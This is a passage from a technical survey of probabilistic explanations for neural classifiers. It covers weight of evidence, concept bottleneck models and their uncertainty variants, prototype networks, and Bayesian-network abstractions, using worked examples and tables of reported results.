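If the four phrases are equally common and each appears with its usual verdict 90% of the time, "not" and "bad" each occur equally often in positive and negative reviews. Each word alone therefore has a weight of evidence of zero, but together they have a weight of log 9, or 2.20, for "positive". If the words are added one at a time, the second gets the full 2.20. Averaging over both orders gives each word 1.10, so "bad" appears to be evidence for a positive review, although it is only when "not" is also present.

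A better solution is to treat the phrase as one piece of evidence. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues do this by allowing groups of inputs, and a latent feature such as "faint praise" can also represent the phrase as a unit if the network has learned one. DoLFIn's encoder can also give "bad" different shares when it follows "not". However, latent features can interact just as words do, so their weights still may not add up.

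### Support for one class rather than another

With more than two classes, whether a feature supports one class depends on which other class it is compared with. Suppose a network sorts news into sport, business and technology, and a feature for mentions of money is present in 20% of sport items, 60% of business items and 40% of technology items. The feature supports technology when the alternative is sport, with a weight of log(0.4/0.2) = 0.69, but counts against technology when the alternative is business, with a weight of log(0.4/0.6) = −0.41.

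The weight for technology against all other classes depends on how common those classes are relative to each other. If sport and business are equally common, 40% of the other items mention money, and the weight is zero. If sport is three times as common as business, the share falls to 30% and the weight rises to 0.29. The prior of technology itself still cancels. Comparing one class with only one other class avoids the dependence on relative frequencies.

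Halpern and Pucella propose another way to handle several hypotheses without a prior. They divide the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis by the sum of these probabilities. For the money feature, this gives sport 0.17, business 0.50 and technology 0.33. These numbers determine how the evidence would turn any given prior into a posterior. They sum to one, but Halpern and Pucella advise against thinking of them as probabilities of the hypotheses.

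Comparing every pair of classes would be impractical for a classifier with hundreds of them, so Alvarez-Melis and colleagues rule out groups of classes in steps. A medical explanation might first show why the symptoms favour viral over bacterial diseases, and then why they favour flu over other viral diseases. If no natural grouping exists, their method roughly halves the remaining classes at each step, so a thousand classes take about ten steps.

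### The argument for weight of evidence

The philosopher Wesley Salmon made a closely related distinction in *Statistical Explanation* (1971), where he argued that explanatory facts must be statistically relevant, meaning that they change the probability of the event. He was responding to Carl Hempel, who had argued that an explanation shows why an event was to be expected. In Salmon's example, John Jones takes vitamin C and recovers from a cold within a week. Almost everyone who takes vitamin C recovers within a week, so the recovery was to be expected. But colds usually clear up in that time anyway, so taking the vitamin doesn't explain the recovery. In the terms used here, the posterior is high and the weight of evidence is zero.

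Applied to classifiers, the argument for weight of evidence over posterior support has four premises:

1. An explanation of a decision should identify features that made a difference to it.
2. A feature makes a difference if it changes the probability of the class.
3. Posterior support does not show this change, because it combines the feature's evidence with a prior that is the same for every input.
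4. Weight of evidence shows the change and leaves out the prior.

Premise 3 follows from Bayes' rule, and the running-time example confirms it. Premise 4 needs a reason for using logarithms of odds instead of subtracting the prior from the posterior. The difference between the two probabilities has the right sign, but its size depends on the prior. The same evidence from "boring" adds 0.4 to a prior of 0.4 but 0.3 to a prior of 0.1. *Weight of Evidence*, a later survey by Good, derives the measure from three conditions. It should depend only on how probable the evidence is under the hypothesis and under its negation, determine the posterior once the prior is given, and add up over successive pieces of evidence. Only weight of evidence satisfies all three, apart from the choice of unit.

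Premise 2 is the weakest. A feature can change the probability of a class because it tends to accompany another feature that the network uses. If long reviews are usually negative and also tend to mention the running time, mentioning the running time will have a weight of evidence even if the network uses only length. Salmon regarded the rise in probability as a by-product of something more fundamental. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wesley Salmon*, he held that explaining an event means exhibiting the causal mechanisms behind it. Weight of evidence measures how much an observer can learn about the decision from a feature, but finding out what the feature causes requires changing it inside the network.

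Another objection is that calculating weight of evidence requires likelihoods, the probabilities of the evidence given each class. Most neural classifiers compute only the reverse, the probability of each class given the input. Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues therefore fit a second model to the network's predictions. Their 2019 paper, *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations*, applies this method to a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. They divided each image into squares of 7 by 7 pixels and trained another neural network to estimate the likelihoods. For one image, the explanation showed which squares favoured a 9 or a 4 over a 3 or a 7. The accuracy of these weights depends on the second network's estimates. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) makes the general point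 that a ratio of modelled likelihoods must be calibrated before it can count as weight of evidence.

This objection has less force for single latent features. If a feature is either present or absent, its weight depends only on how often the network predicts the class when the feature is present and how often it predicts the class overall. DoLFIn already counts the first frequency, which was q(positive | f_1) = 0.75 in the earlier example. The feature's weight is 1.10 if the network calls half of all texts positive, but −0.29 if it calls 80% positive. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) similarly calculates weights for concepts extracted from image classifiers, such as "regular pigmentation" in a picture of a skin lesion. The difficulty returns when features depend on one another, because ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 possible combinations and most datasets contain too few examples of each.

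### What happens when people use it

People often neglect priors. In a study of breast cancer diagnosis, which the 2019 paper recounts, most doctors estimated a posterior about ten times too high. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026) adds that people can neglect how common the evidence is. These errors are a reason to show the prior separately, but they also suggest that users may fail to include it when they need the probability of the class.

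Alvarez-Melis and colleagues looked for this problem in interviews with ten machine learning practitioners, chosen at random from 41 who answered a survey. The participants, who had rated their familiarity with weight of evidence at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 7, first worked through a tutorial of about 40 minutes. They then used weight of evidence to explain a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) that sorted news articles into six categories using 59 features, such as length and number of links. The sessions averaged 1.7 hours.

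Seven of the ten participants struggled with prior probabilities, and the group spent a third of its tutorial time on them. Most eventually ignored the priors or used them incorrectly. They could still answer main-task questions where priors were relevant, perhaps because the display already included the priors. Seven participants accurately explained how the classifier ruled out groups of categories, while two gave wrong answers because they confused a negative weight with a negative feature value. The study shows that practitioners can use these explanations after training, but it had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that they do better with these explanations than with others.

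*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment that did make a comparison. It tested a proposal from *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) that software should offer evidence for and against each hypothesis instead of recommending one. The 302 participants judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price, with help from a naive Bayes classifier that was wrong about half of the houses.

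| What participants saw | Brier score | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prediction and its evidence | 0.29 | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| The same evidence without the prediction | 0.30 | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| Evidence for all three classes, without the prediction | 0.27 | 53.3% | 24.4% |

The Brier score measures the error of the participants' stated probabilities, so lower is better. Over-reliance is the share of the classifier's wrong answers that participants matched, and under-reliance is the share of its correct answers that they did not match. Showing evidence for every class gave the best Brier score and much less over-reliance than showing a recommendation, but somewhat more under-reliance. The evidence could also mislead participants. For one expensive house, it favored "medium", and in a follow-up study everyone who saw evidence for every class chose "medium".

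The three prices were equally common in Le and colleagues' data, so participants could safely ignore the priors. The experiment supports showing evidence for several classes side by side, but it does not test whether people can combine weights with unequal priors.

### Testing other explanation methods

In *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (September 2026), Conti, Daka and colleagues used weight of evidence to check explanations from two other methods, LIME and SHAP. Both score the importance of each input feature for a prediction, and SHAP does so with Shapley values. Both can involve random sampling, so repeated runs on the same input may rank the features differently.

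Conti and colleagues state a hypothesis such as "sex and passenger class are the relevant features" and run the method many times. The prior gives each feature an equal chance of being relevant or irrelevant, so a hypothesis that names two features has a prior of 1/4. The posterior is the share of runs that select exactly the named features. If 40 of 50 runs do so, the odds rise from 1/3 to 4 and the weight is log 12, or 2.48. The weight is infinite if all runs do so and minus infinity if none do.

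The hypothesis about sex and passenger class was tested on a random forest that predicted who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. Across 50 passengers, LIME gave the hypothesis an infinite weight for 27 and a finite positive weight for the other 23. SHAP gave the same answer on every run, selecting sex and class for 23 passengers, as hypothesized, but not for the other 27. These 27 mismatches are not necessarily errors, because a feature such as age may matter more for some passengers than for the group as a whole.

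In another test, Conti and colleagues generated data with three informative features and seven noisy copies of them. With little noise, the features LIME selected matched the random forest's ranking much better than they matched the three original features, which suggests that the forest was relying on the copies. With more noise, the two levels of agreement became similar. At an intermediate level of noise, LIME matched the original features better than it matched the forest. Using a smaller neighbourhood around each input removed this difference, so LIME's default setting had probably produced unfaithful explanations.

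When no outside hypothesis was available, Conti and colleagues used the features with the highest average importance over all runs. On four real datasets with 50 cases each, SHAP reached an infinite weight of evidence in 50, 25, 41 and 50 cases, compared with 5, 11, 0 and 5 for LIME. Here the weight measures only consistency between runs. Conti and colleagues prove that it tends to infinity as the variation between runs disappears, so a method that always named the same irrelevant features would also get an infinite weight. The number of selected features could also vary in these tests, and the prior covers every set that includes the named features, while the posterior counts only runs that select exactly those features. Because these are different events, the difference in log odds is not strictly a weight of evidence.

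## Named concepts predicted as distributions

Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models (CBMs) in 2020. A CBM's features have names, unlike DoLFIn's, so people can check whether an input contains them. Given a photograph of a bird, a CBM first predicts whether the bird has black wings, a white belly and so on, and then predicts the species from those predictions alone. Training a CBM requires labels for both the concepts and the classes. Researchers often test CBMs on CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with labels for 112 yes-or-no concepts.

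A standard CBM gives each concept its own presence probability. Later models replace these separate numbers with richer distributions. Some of these distributions describe which concepts tend to occur together, so learning whether one concept is present changes the probabilities of others. Others describe how uncertain the model is about a concept, and why.

### Soft and hard bottlenecks

A CBM's encoder turns an image x into a list of numbers, from which a linear layer calculates one logit μ_j(x) for each concept j. A logit is a log odds, which the logistic function σ converts into a probability:

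p_j = σ(μ_j(x)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−μ_j(x)))

The last part of the network, the head, predicts the class y. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, distinguishes two forms of CBM by what the head receives. In a soft CBM it receives the probabilities themselves:

p(y | x) = head(y; p_1, …, p_C)

In a hard CBM the head only ever receives a list c of definite answers, 1 for "present" and 0 for "absent". The model averages the head's outputs over all possible lists, weighted by their probabilities:

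p(y | x) = sum over all lists c of head(y; c) × p(c | x)

With 112 concepts there are 2^112 possible lists, so in practice models average over a random sample of them. A standard CBM treats the concepts as independent given the image, so p(c | x) is the product of the individual concept probabilities.

Hard and soft CBMs can give different outputs from the same concept probability. Suppose the only concept is "black wings", with a probability of 0.7, and the head gives "crow" a probability of 0.95 if the wings are black and 0.10 if they are not. The hard CBM's output is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10, or about 0.70. In a soft CBM, a typical head multiplies 0.7 by a weight and adds a constant to get the log odds of "crow". These are 70% of the way from −2.20 (a probability of 0.10) to 2.94 (a probability of 0.95), which is 1.40, or a probability of 0.80.

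The hard CBM uses 0.7 as the chance that the wings are black, while the soft CBM uses it as if it were a degree of blackness. The hard CBM's average applies the law of total probability, which DoLFIn's formula only resembles. This average is exact within the model because the head receives information about the image only through the concepts. Soft CBMs are also prone to leakage, in which the probabilities carry extra information about the class. Hard CBMs avoid this but are often less accurate, although the loss in Park's tests on CUB was only 0.3 percentage points.

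Because the class depends only on the concepts, a user who notices a mistaken concept can correct it and get a new prediction. In a hard CBM, the user replaces the predicted concept with the true answer. In a soft CBM, someone has to decide which numbers stand for "yes" and "no". Koh and colleagues used the 95th and 5th percentiles, respectively, of the concept's logits in the training data.

### Correlated logits

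Suppose a user tells a standard CBM that a bird's main colour is yellow. The predicted probability of a yellow crown does not change, although the new fact makes a yellow crown more likely. Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, solved this problem by treating the logits as random quantities. For each image, their network outputs an average logit for every concept and a covariance matrix Σ, a table that records how strongly each pair of logits varies together:

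η ~ Normal(μ(x), Σ(x)), and concept j is present with probability σ(η_j)

A simpler version uses one matrix for all images, which lets a user inspect the relationships between concepts for the whole dataset. In both versions, fixing the logit of concept 1 at a new value η_1′ shifts the average logit of concept 2 according to a standard property of the normal distribution:

new average of η_2 = μ_2 + (Σ_21 / Σ_11) × (η_1′ − μ_1)

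The user supplies a "yes" or "no" instead of a logit, so Vandenhirtz and colleagues choose the logit that makes the user's answer most probable, within a region that contains 99% of the distribution. When the user corrects a single concept, its logit always moves by 2.58 standard deviations.

Park objects that the rule then updates the other concepts using the chosen logit instead of the user's answer. For example, suppose two concepts' logits each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.8, so each concept has a probability of 0.5. If the user confirms the first, the rule sets its logit to 2.58, which raises the second's mean logit to 2.06 and its probability to about 0.87. Under the same distribution, the correct probability of the second concept given the first is only about 0.57, because a concept can easily be present even when its logit is near zero.

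The rule still helped on CUB, where corrections improved Stochastic CBMs more than hard CBMs. In Park's tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs of everyday objects and animals, the accuracy of Stochastic CBMs fell after the first few corrections. Park attributes the fall to these oversized shifts.

### Latent classes and exact corrections

Park's own model, the Latent Class CBM, explains why concepts occur together by assuming a hidden type, or latent class, behind each image. A latent class is a typical combination of concepts, such as black wings with a black body. The model learns these combinations from the concept labels, and they need not correspond to the classes that it predicts. Within a latent class the concepts are independent:

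p(c | x) = sum over latent classes k of π_k(x) × product over concepts j of P(c_j | k, x)

The weight π_k(x) is the probability that image x belongs to latent class k. When a user reveals a concept's value, the model uses Bayes' rule to update the weights. It multiplies each weight by the probability of that value within the class, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The concept probabilities within each class stay the same.

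Park illustrates the idea with earrings and necklaces, which tend to occur together because both are typical of people who have dressed up. Suppose a photograph is equally likely to show a dressed-up or a casually dressed person, with the following probabilities.

| Latent class | Weight before | P(earrings) | P(necklace) | Weight once earrings are confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dressed up | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
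| Casual | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.2 |

Before the correction, the probability of a necklace is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.50. Confirming the earrings multiplies the two weights by 0.8 and 0.2, which gives 0.4 and 0.1, or 0.8 and 0.2 after rescaling. The probability of a necklace rises to 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65. If the user had reported no earrings, it would have fallen to 0.35.

The earrings multiply the odds of "dressed up" by 4, which is a weight of evidence of ln 4, or about 1.39. Because the concepts are independent within each latent class, the weights from several corrections add up without the double counting that affected "boring" and "tedious".

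The model can also account for users' mistakes. If a user answers wrongly 20% of the time, the probability of a "yes" about earrings is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 for a dressed-up person and 0.32 for a casual one. A "yes" then raises the probability of a necklace only to 0.59.

### Results on bird photographs

Park compared the models on CUB, averaging over ten training runs. The corrections came from a simulated user who always revealed the true value of the concept whose probability was closest to 0.5.

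| Model | Correct species | Calibration error | Joint loss | Correct species after five corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft CBM | 67.54% | 2.38 | 16.46 | not reported |
| Hard CBM | 67.26% | 2.42 | 16.63 | 76.8% |
| Stochastic CBM | 69.85% | 1.79 | 9.17 | 87.5% |
| Latent Class CBM | 72.35% | 1.09 | 1.21 | 96.9% |

The calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between a concept's predicted probability and its observed frequency, with predictions grouped by probability. The joint loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the full correct list of 112 concepts. A loss of 1.21 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.3 for the whole list, compared with about 1 in 10,000 for the Stochastic CBM and less than 1 in 10 million for the soft and hard CBMs. The soft and hard CBMs still predict 95% of individual concepts correctly, and their separate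 probabilities are fairly accurate, but multiplying those probabilities gives a very poor estimate of which concepts occur together.

CUB suits the Latent Class CBM unusually well. Vandenhirtz and colleagues note that all photographs of a species share the same concept labels, so the dataset contains at most 200 different lists of concepts. Park used 200 latent classes and initialised them by grouping the training images according to their concept labels, so the model could start with classes close to the possible lists. Some latent classes still combine several similar-looking species, such as crows, blackbirds and other uniformly black birds.

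The Latent Class CBM had smaller advantages on CIFAR-10, where labels vary from image to image. Its joint loss was 33.2, compared with 37.3 for the Stochastic CBM, and its accuracy was 71.5%, compared with 70.9%. When Park removed 70% of CUB's concept labels from training, the Stochastic CBM was more accurate (67.3% compared with 65.6%).

The shared labels also affect what a concept probability means. If a leaf hides a bird's crown, the label for "black crown" still follows the species. When the probabilities are calibrated, 80% of the birds given a 0.8 for "black crown" belong to species labelled as having one, but the share of photographs that show a black crown may differ. For CIFAR-10, the labels came from CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, so calibration there means agreement with CLIP. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023) describes training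 on concept labels that record people's uncertainty as values between 0 and 1 instead of yes or no.

Corrections helped less when the simulated user made mistakes. When the user answered wrongly 20% of the time on CUB, a Latent Class CBM that accounted for this error rate reached an average accuracy of 93.7% over all correction steps, compared with at most 84.0% for the other models. When it trusted every answer, it reached 82.3%, slightly less than a hard CBM that did the same. The advantage depends on knowing the user's error rate, which the simulation provided but a real application would have to estimate.

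### Why a correction is not an ablation

Papers on concept bottleneck models call a concept correction an "intervention", but in causal statistics an intervention means setting a variable regardless of its usual causes. A correction supplies a fact about the input, and the model conditions on it. For example, learning that someone is wearing earrings makes it more likely that they are also wearing a necklace, but putting earrings on them does not.

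An ablation forces a value inside the network, much like putting the earrings on. In the example above, a correction raises the probability of a necklace to 0.65, but forcing the head's input for earrings to 1 leaves it at 0.50. Suppose the head ignores earrings and gives the class "wedding guest" a probability of 0.9 with a necklace and 0.3 without one. Correcting the earrings then raises the model's output from 0.60 to 0.69, while the ablation leaves it at 0.60, which correctly shows that the head does not use earrings.

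In a standard concept bottleneck model (CBM), the two operations have the same effect because a correction changes only the corrected concept. In models with dependent concepts, the gain from a correction measures how informative the corrected value is rather than how heavily the prediction head relies on that concept.

To show what the head relies on, Park uses its weights. The contribution of concept j to class y is

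contribution = W_yj × (p_j − average p_j)

where W_yj is the head's weight and the average covers the training images. A concept can therefore support a class by being absent. For a photograph of a rose-breasted grosbeak, the strongest evidence was that the belly and breast did not have a solid pattern.

The contributions and the score of an average image add up exactly to the expected logit of the class. They do not add up to the model's output, because a model with a hard bottleneck averages probabilities instead of logits. In the crow example, the expected logit is 1.40, which corresponds to a probability of 0.80, but the user sees the hard CBM's output of 0.70.

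### Uncertainty about a single concept

A presence probability of 0.5 does not show whether the concept is hard to see or the model has learned too little about it. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023) observe in *Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models* that a photograph can leave it unclear whether a concept is present. Their model, ProbCBM, represents each concept by an embedding, a list of numbers that can hold more detail than one probability. For each image, it predicts a Gaussian distribution over the embedding instead of a fixed list, and the spread of that distribution is the feature uncertainty. The model derives its uncertainty about the class from its uncertainty about the concepts, so a user can trace doubt about the species to doubt about, say, the colour of the wings. The Gaussian treats the entries of the embeddings as independent, so it does not record which concepts occur together.

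ProbCBM multiplies the variances of all the entries to reduce the spread to one number. If an embedding had two entries with variances of 0.5 and 0.2, its uncertainty would be 0.10. This number describes the embedding and is not a margin of error for the presence probability. For one photograph of a bird with white underparts, ProbCBM gave that concept a probability of 1.00 and an uncertainty of 0.68, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The 0.68 is not the chance of an error, so it is useful only if higher values tend to accompany less reliable or less visible concepts.

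The 2025 paper *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* tested this. In its sample images, ProbCBM often reported low uncertainty for unclear concepts. The researchers also covered random parts of CUB photographs with blocks of three sizes and measured how the uncertainty changed for concepts the models had predicted correctly. In two CBMs without learned spreads, the simple variance p(1 − p) usually rose when a block covered part of the image. ProbCBM's uncertainty was largely unaffected, and its fluctuations had no apparent connection to whether the bird was visible.

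This is evidence against reading ProbCBM's spread as a measure of visibility, but the test has limits. The researchers were promoting a competing training method, and they trained all parts of ProbCBM together, although its developers trained them in sequence. CUB's labels are also shared within a species, so a model that recognises a species by its beak can be rightly confident about the label for its hidden belly. The spread had some use on a dataset of animal photographs, where ProbCBM overtook the competing method after about eight corrections when each model's own uncertainty determined which concept to correct next.

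### Prototypes with a spread

Vadillo, Santana and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Explanations Through Probabilistic Self-Explainable Neural Networks*, apply distributions to prototypes, typical examples that a network learns for each class. Their network, Prob-PSENN, classifies an image by its distance from the prototypes, and a decoder can turn each prototype into a picture for the user. A person can write the digit 4 in several ways, so Prob-PSENN learns a Gaussian distribution over prototypes for each class instead of a fixed set. To classify an image, it draws one prototype r_i per class and calculates

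p(class i | x, prototypes) = softmax over classes of −(distance between x and r_i)²

where the distance is between the encoded image and the prototype. It repeats this with new draws and averages the results. Each image therefore has a distribution of distances for every class, and Vadillo and colleagues derive two kinds of uncertainty from these distributions.

If the distances to the 4s and the 9s overlap heavily, the image is ambiguous between the two digits, and the user can see prototypes of both that resemble it. If the image is far from every prototype, the explanation is uninformative because none of them resembles it. Vadillo and colleagues express this second uncertainty as a rank. A rank of 0.99 means the image is at least as far from its nearest class of prototypes as 99% of that class's training images are.

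Using MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and K-MNIST (Japanese characters), they checked the rank against the errors of an older prototype network that did not use distributions.

| Dataset | Images with a rank above 0.99 | Error rate on those images | Error rate on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.0% | 23.7% | 0.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 9.2% | 40.0% | 6.8% |
| K-MNIST | 11.2% | 51.0% | 4.4% |

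Users can rely on the rank to order images by difficulty. Prob-PSENN became more accurate when it declined to classify the difficult ones, with its accuracy on K-MNIST rising from 96.6% to 99.5%. But the rank is not accurate as a proportion, so users cannot rely on it to state how unusual an image is. If new images resembled the training images, about 1% should have ranked above 0.99, but between 3% and 11% did.

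The spread of the prototypes means something different from the spread in ProbCBM. A wide distribution for the digit 4 shows that people write 4s in many ways, and the network may have learned this variation well. Uncertainty about a particular image appears only in its distances to the prototypes.

### Ambiguity and lack of knowledge

The two kinds of uncertainty in Prob-PSENN are generally called aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty is ambiguity in the input, which remains however much the model learns. Epistemic uncertainty is the model's lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux et al., 2026) gives the example "The waiter was efficient, I suppose." A CBM might assign a probability of 0.6 to the concept "praise for the service" because it has seen few phrases like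 "I suppose", or because the sentence really is ambivalent. More training examples would help in the first case, but the second needs a person's judgement.

Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*, explain why a model's predicted probabilities alone cannot separate the two. Let p* be the proportions of answers that an unlimited number of competent annotators would give, and p the model's prediction. They define

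epistemic uncertainty = KL(p* ‖ p), aleatoric uncertainty = H(p*)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and H is the entropy, which is zero when everyone agrees and highest when the answers are evenly split. Suppose the model predicts 50% "yes". If annotators are also evenly split, the epistemic uncertainty is 0 and the aleatoric uncertainty is 0.69. If all annotators answer "yes", the two values are reversed. The prediction is the same in both cases, so no formula applied to it can distinguish them. In a benchmark of nineteen methods that tried to separate the two, the resulting estimates still had rank correlations of at least 0.78. (A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put cases in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated.)

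CREDENCE, the model by Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, estimates epistemic uncertainty and ambiguity with different parts of the network. Five concept predictors, called heads, each give a probability for every concept, and the variance between the heads measures epistemic uncertainty. A separate output, trained on annotators' answers, predicts ambiguity. CREDENCE also reports an interval from the lowest to the highest of the five probabilities. If the heads give 0.55, 0.60, 0.62, 0.70 and 0.78, the interval is 0.55 to 0.78. Such a set of candidate probabilities is called a credal set. The interval shows only how far the five heads differ. They all learn from the same data, so they can share a mistake, and the correct probability may lie outside the interval.

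The main test used CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews labeled for food, service, ambiance and noise. With RoBERTa as the encoder, disagreement between heads had a rank correlation of 0.287 with errors in the final prediction, compared with 0.189 for an ordinary ensemble of CBMs and 0.156 for ProbCBM. Mukherjee and colleagues describe these correlations as moderate. The ambiguity output had a correlation of 0.785 with annotators' uncertainty, compared with 0.356 for the best competing method.

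Most of this second advantage comes from the training labels. Without the ambiguity output, CREDENCE's correlation fell to 0.356, and a version that learned ambiguity without annotators' labels reached 0.523. The measure of annotators' uncertainty, the share who answered "unknown", is also imperfect. About three quarters of the labels for noise were "unknown", and annotators may all agree on that answer if a review never mentions noise. The ambiguity output therefore partly detects missing information instead of disagreement.

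Splitting the reviews at the median of each measure gives clearer evidence that the two measures differ. The table shows the accuracy of the final prediction.

| | Low predicted ambiguity | High predicted ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Heads mostly agree | 78.8% | 85.7% |
| Heads disagree more | 56.6% | 65.3% |

Accuracy is about 20 points lower when the heads disagree, whether ambiguity is high or low. Ambiguity itself is not associated with more errors. For example, the one-word review "Disappointing." received a high ambiguity score because it does not mention food or service, but CREDENCE easily classified it as negative.

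Mukherjee and colleagues also report that correcting the five most ambiguous concepts raised accuracy on CEBaB by 18.7 points, while correcting the five with the greatest disagreement between heads raised it by 6.4. These figures are hard to interpret because CEBaB has only four concepts, so both procedures should have corrected all of them. On SST2, a dataset of film reviews, the gains were 19.1 and 2.1 points. CREDENCE had 20 concepts for SST2, but a language model had supplied their labels and there was no data on annotator disagreement.

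The structural separation paper trains a separate output for each kind of uncertainty. One is trained to predict the entropy of the annotators' answers. If three out of five annotators say "positive" and two say "unknown", its target is 0.67. The other is trained to predict the size of the model's errors on each concept. Neither output can affect the other's training. The correlation between them fell to about zero within 10 to 20 passes through the data, while it stayed above 0.7 in competing methods.

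As the researchers stress, a low correlation does not guarantee that each output measures what its name suggests. The error target is a particular weakness. If annotators are evenly split on a yes-or-no concept, the best possible prediction is 0.5, which differs by 0.5 from either label. The epistemic output therefore learns to indicate a lack of knowledge even though further learning could not improve the prediction.

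### Does the uncertainty affect the decision?

A model can calculate feature uncertainty without using it in its predictions. CREDENCE's classifier receives only the average of the five heads, so heads at 0.64 and 0.66 lead to the same class as heads at 0.40 and 0.90 with the same average. Developers can use the interval to see how far the class scores might move and to decide which cases to send to a person, but it does not affect the prediction. *ReCBM* (2026) presents a design in which each concept's uncertainty does affect the prediction, by controlling whether that concept may pass evidence to others and whether related concepts should correct it.

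An experiment with language models suggests that information about how certain each attribute is can improve decisions. Chatterjee, Buyukates and Ghosh (2026), in *Tell Me How Sure You Are*, gave three language models written lists of a bird's attributes and asked them to choose among seven to nine species. Adding the annotator's own rating of each attribute ("guessing", "probably" or "definitely") to the same lists raised macro-F1 by 2.0 to 7.8 points. In a similar test with photographs of places, confidence scores attached to the right attributes gave results 14 to 20 points better than scores attached to the wrong ones. The models were therefore responding to which attributes were uncertain, not merely to the presence of extra numbers.

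## Probabilistic models fitted to a finished network

To get explanations from DoLFIn or a concept bottleneck model, developers have to train a new network. Several research groups instead leave an existing classifier unchanged and fit a second, probabilistic model to it. They run many inputs through the classifier, record its outputs and often its hidden activations, and adjust the second model until it matches the record. The probabilities in the resulting explanations come from the second model. The trained classifier is deterministic, so the same image always produces the same activations.

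### From layers to probability tables

A Bayesian network consists of variables connected by arrows. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation* (Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues, 2021) turns a trained neural network into a Bayesian network in three steps.

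First, they compress each chosen layer into a few latent features. They record the layer's neuron values for a whole dataset and apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the values vary most, or independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for features that are as independent of each other as possible. With both methods, a feature is a weighted sum of neuron values plus a constant. Next, they divide each feature's range into intervals, which may have equal widths, contain equal numbers of images or end where images are rare. Finally, they draw an arrow from every feature in one layer to every feature in the next and estimate the tables from the data. If 200 images share a combination of intervals in one layer, and 150 of them fall into the top interval of a feature in the next layer, the table entry is 0.75.

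Their example is a small classifier for MNIST handwritten digits. It has a convolutional layer with 5,408 values, a layer of 42 neurons and an output layer of 10, and it classifies about 98% of validation images correctly. The example reduces each layer to two features, each divided into two intervals labelled 0 and 1, so the Bayesian network has six variables. The first feature of the convolutional layer is 0 in half the images. When the two features of the 42-neuron layer are 1 and 0, the first feature of the output layer is 0 with probability 0.05.

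This 0.05 is a frequency over the dataset. The 42 neuron values determine the ten outputs, so a table that kept all the information would contain only zeros and ones. Intermediate probabilities arise because images with different neuron values share the same combination of intervals. They reflect how much the summary leaves out, not uncertainty in the classifier. The example also has no variables for the digits. Two features with two intervals each have only four combinations, too few to represent ten classes, so answering questions about digits requires a variable for each class.

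With such variables, a user can reason from a feature to the answer or from the answer to a feature. Suppose a feature of the first layer is high in 40% of images, and the classifier answers "7" for 18% of those images and 3% of the others, or 9% overall. Learning that the feature is high doubles the probability of a "7" from 9% to 18%, and learning that the answer was "7" doubles the probability that the feature is high from 40% to 80%. Berthier and colleagues call the first calculation causal reasoning and the second evidential reasoning. Both condition on recorded facts, as a concept correction does, and neither changes the feature inside the classifier to see what happens.

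The answers are accurate only if the arrows capture the real dependencies. Features in the first layer have no arrows between them, so the Bayesian network treats them as independent, whereas PCA only guarantees that they are uncorrelated. Suppose two features can each be low, medium or high, and in every image exactly one of them is at an extreme while the other is medium. If the four possible cases are equally common, the features are uncorrelated and each is high in a quarter of the images. The Bayesian network then gives a probability of 1/16 to both being high, although this never happens. More features would describe the layers better, but the tables grow exponentially. With ten intervals per feature, a table needs 1,000 rows if the previous layer has three features and 10 billion if it has ten.

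Berthier and colleagues prove that the Bayesian network gives every input in the dataset a probability above zero. An input with probability zero must therefore differ from everything in the dataset, so the Bayesian network can be used to flag such inputs. They also propose rebuilding its tables from inputs that the classifier receives in use, to check whether these still resemble the training data. However, the proven property is weak evidence that the Bayesian network describes the classifier well, because a model that gave every possible input the same positive probability would also have it.

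### Measuring a feature's importance by shifting it

In 2022, Alshareef, Berthier and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Latent Features in Neural Networks*, used such Bayesian networks to estimate how important each feature is. They calculate the probability of every training image under the Bayesian network. Then they take one feature, move its recorded value to a neighbouring interval in every image, and calculate the probabilities again. The distance d between the two lists of probabilities determines the feature's weight:

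weight of feature f = exp(d_f) / (sum over all features g of exp(d_g))

In an example with six features, the correlation-based distances ranged from 0.142 to 0.448. The formula turns these into weights between 0.141 and 0.192, close to the 0.167 each feature would get if all were equally important.

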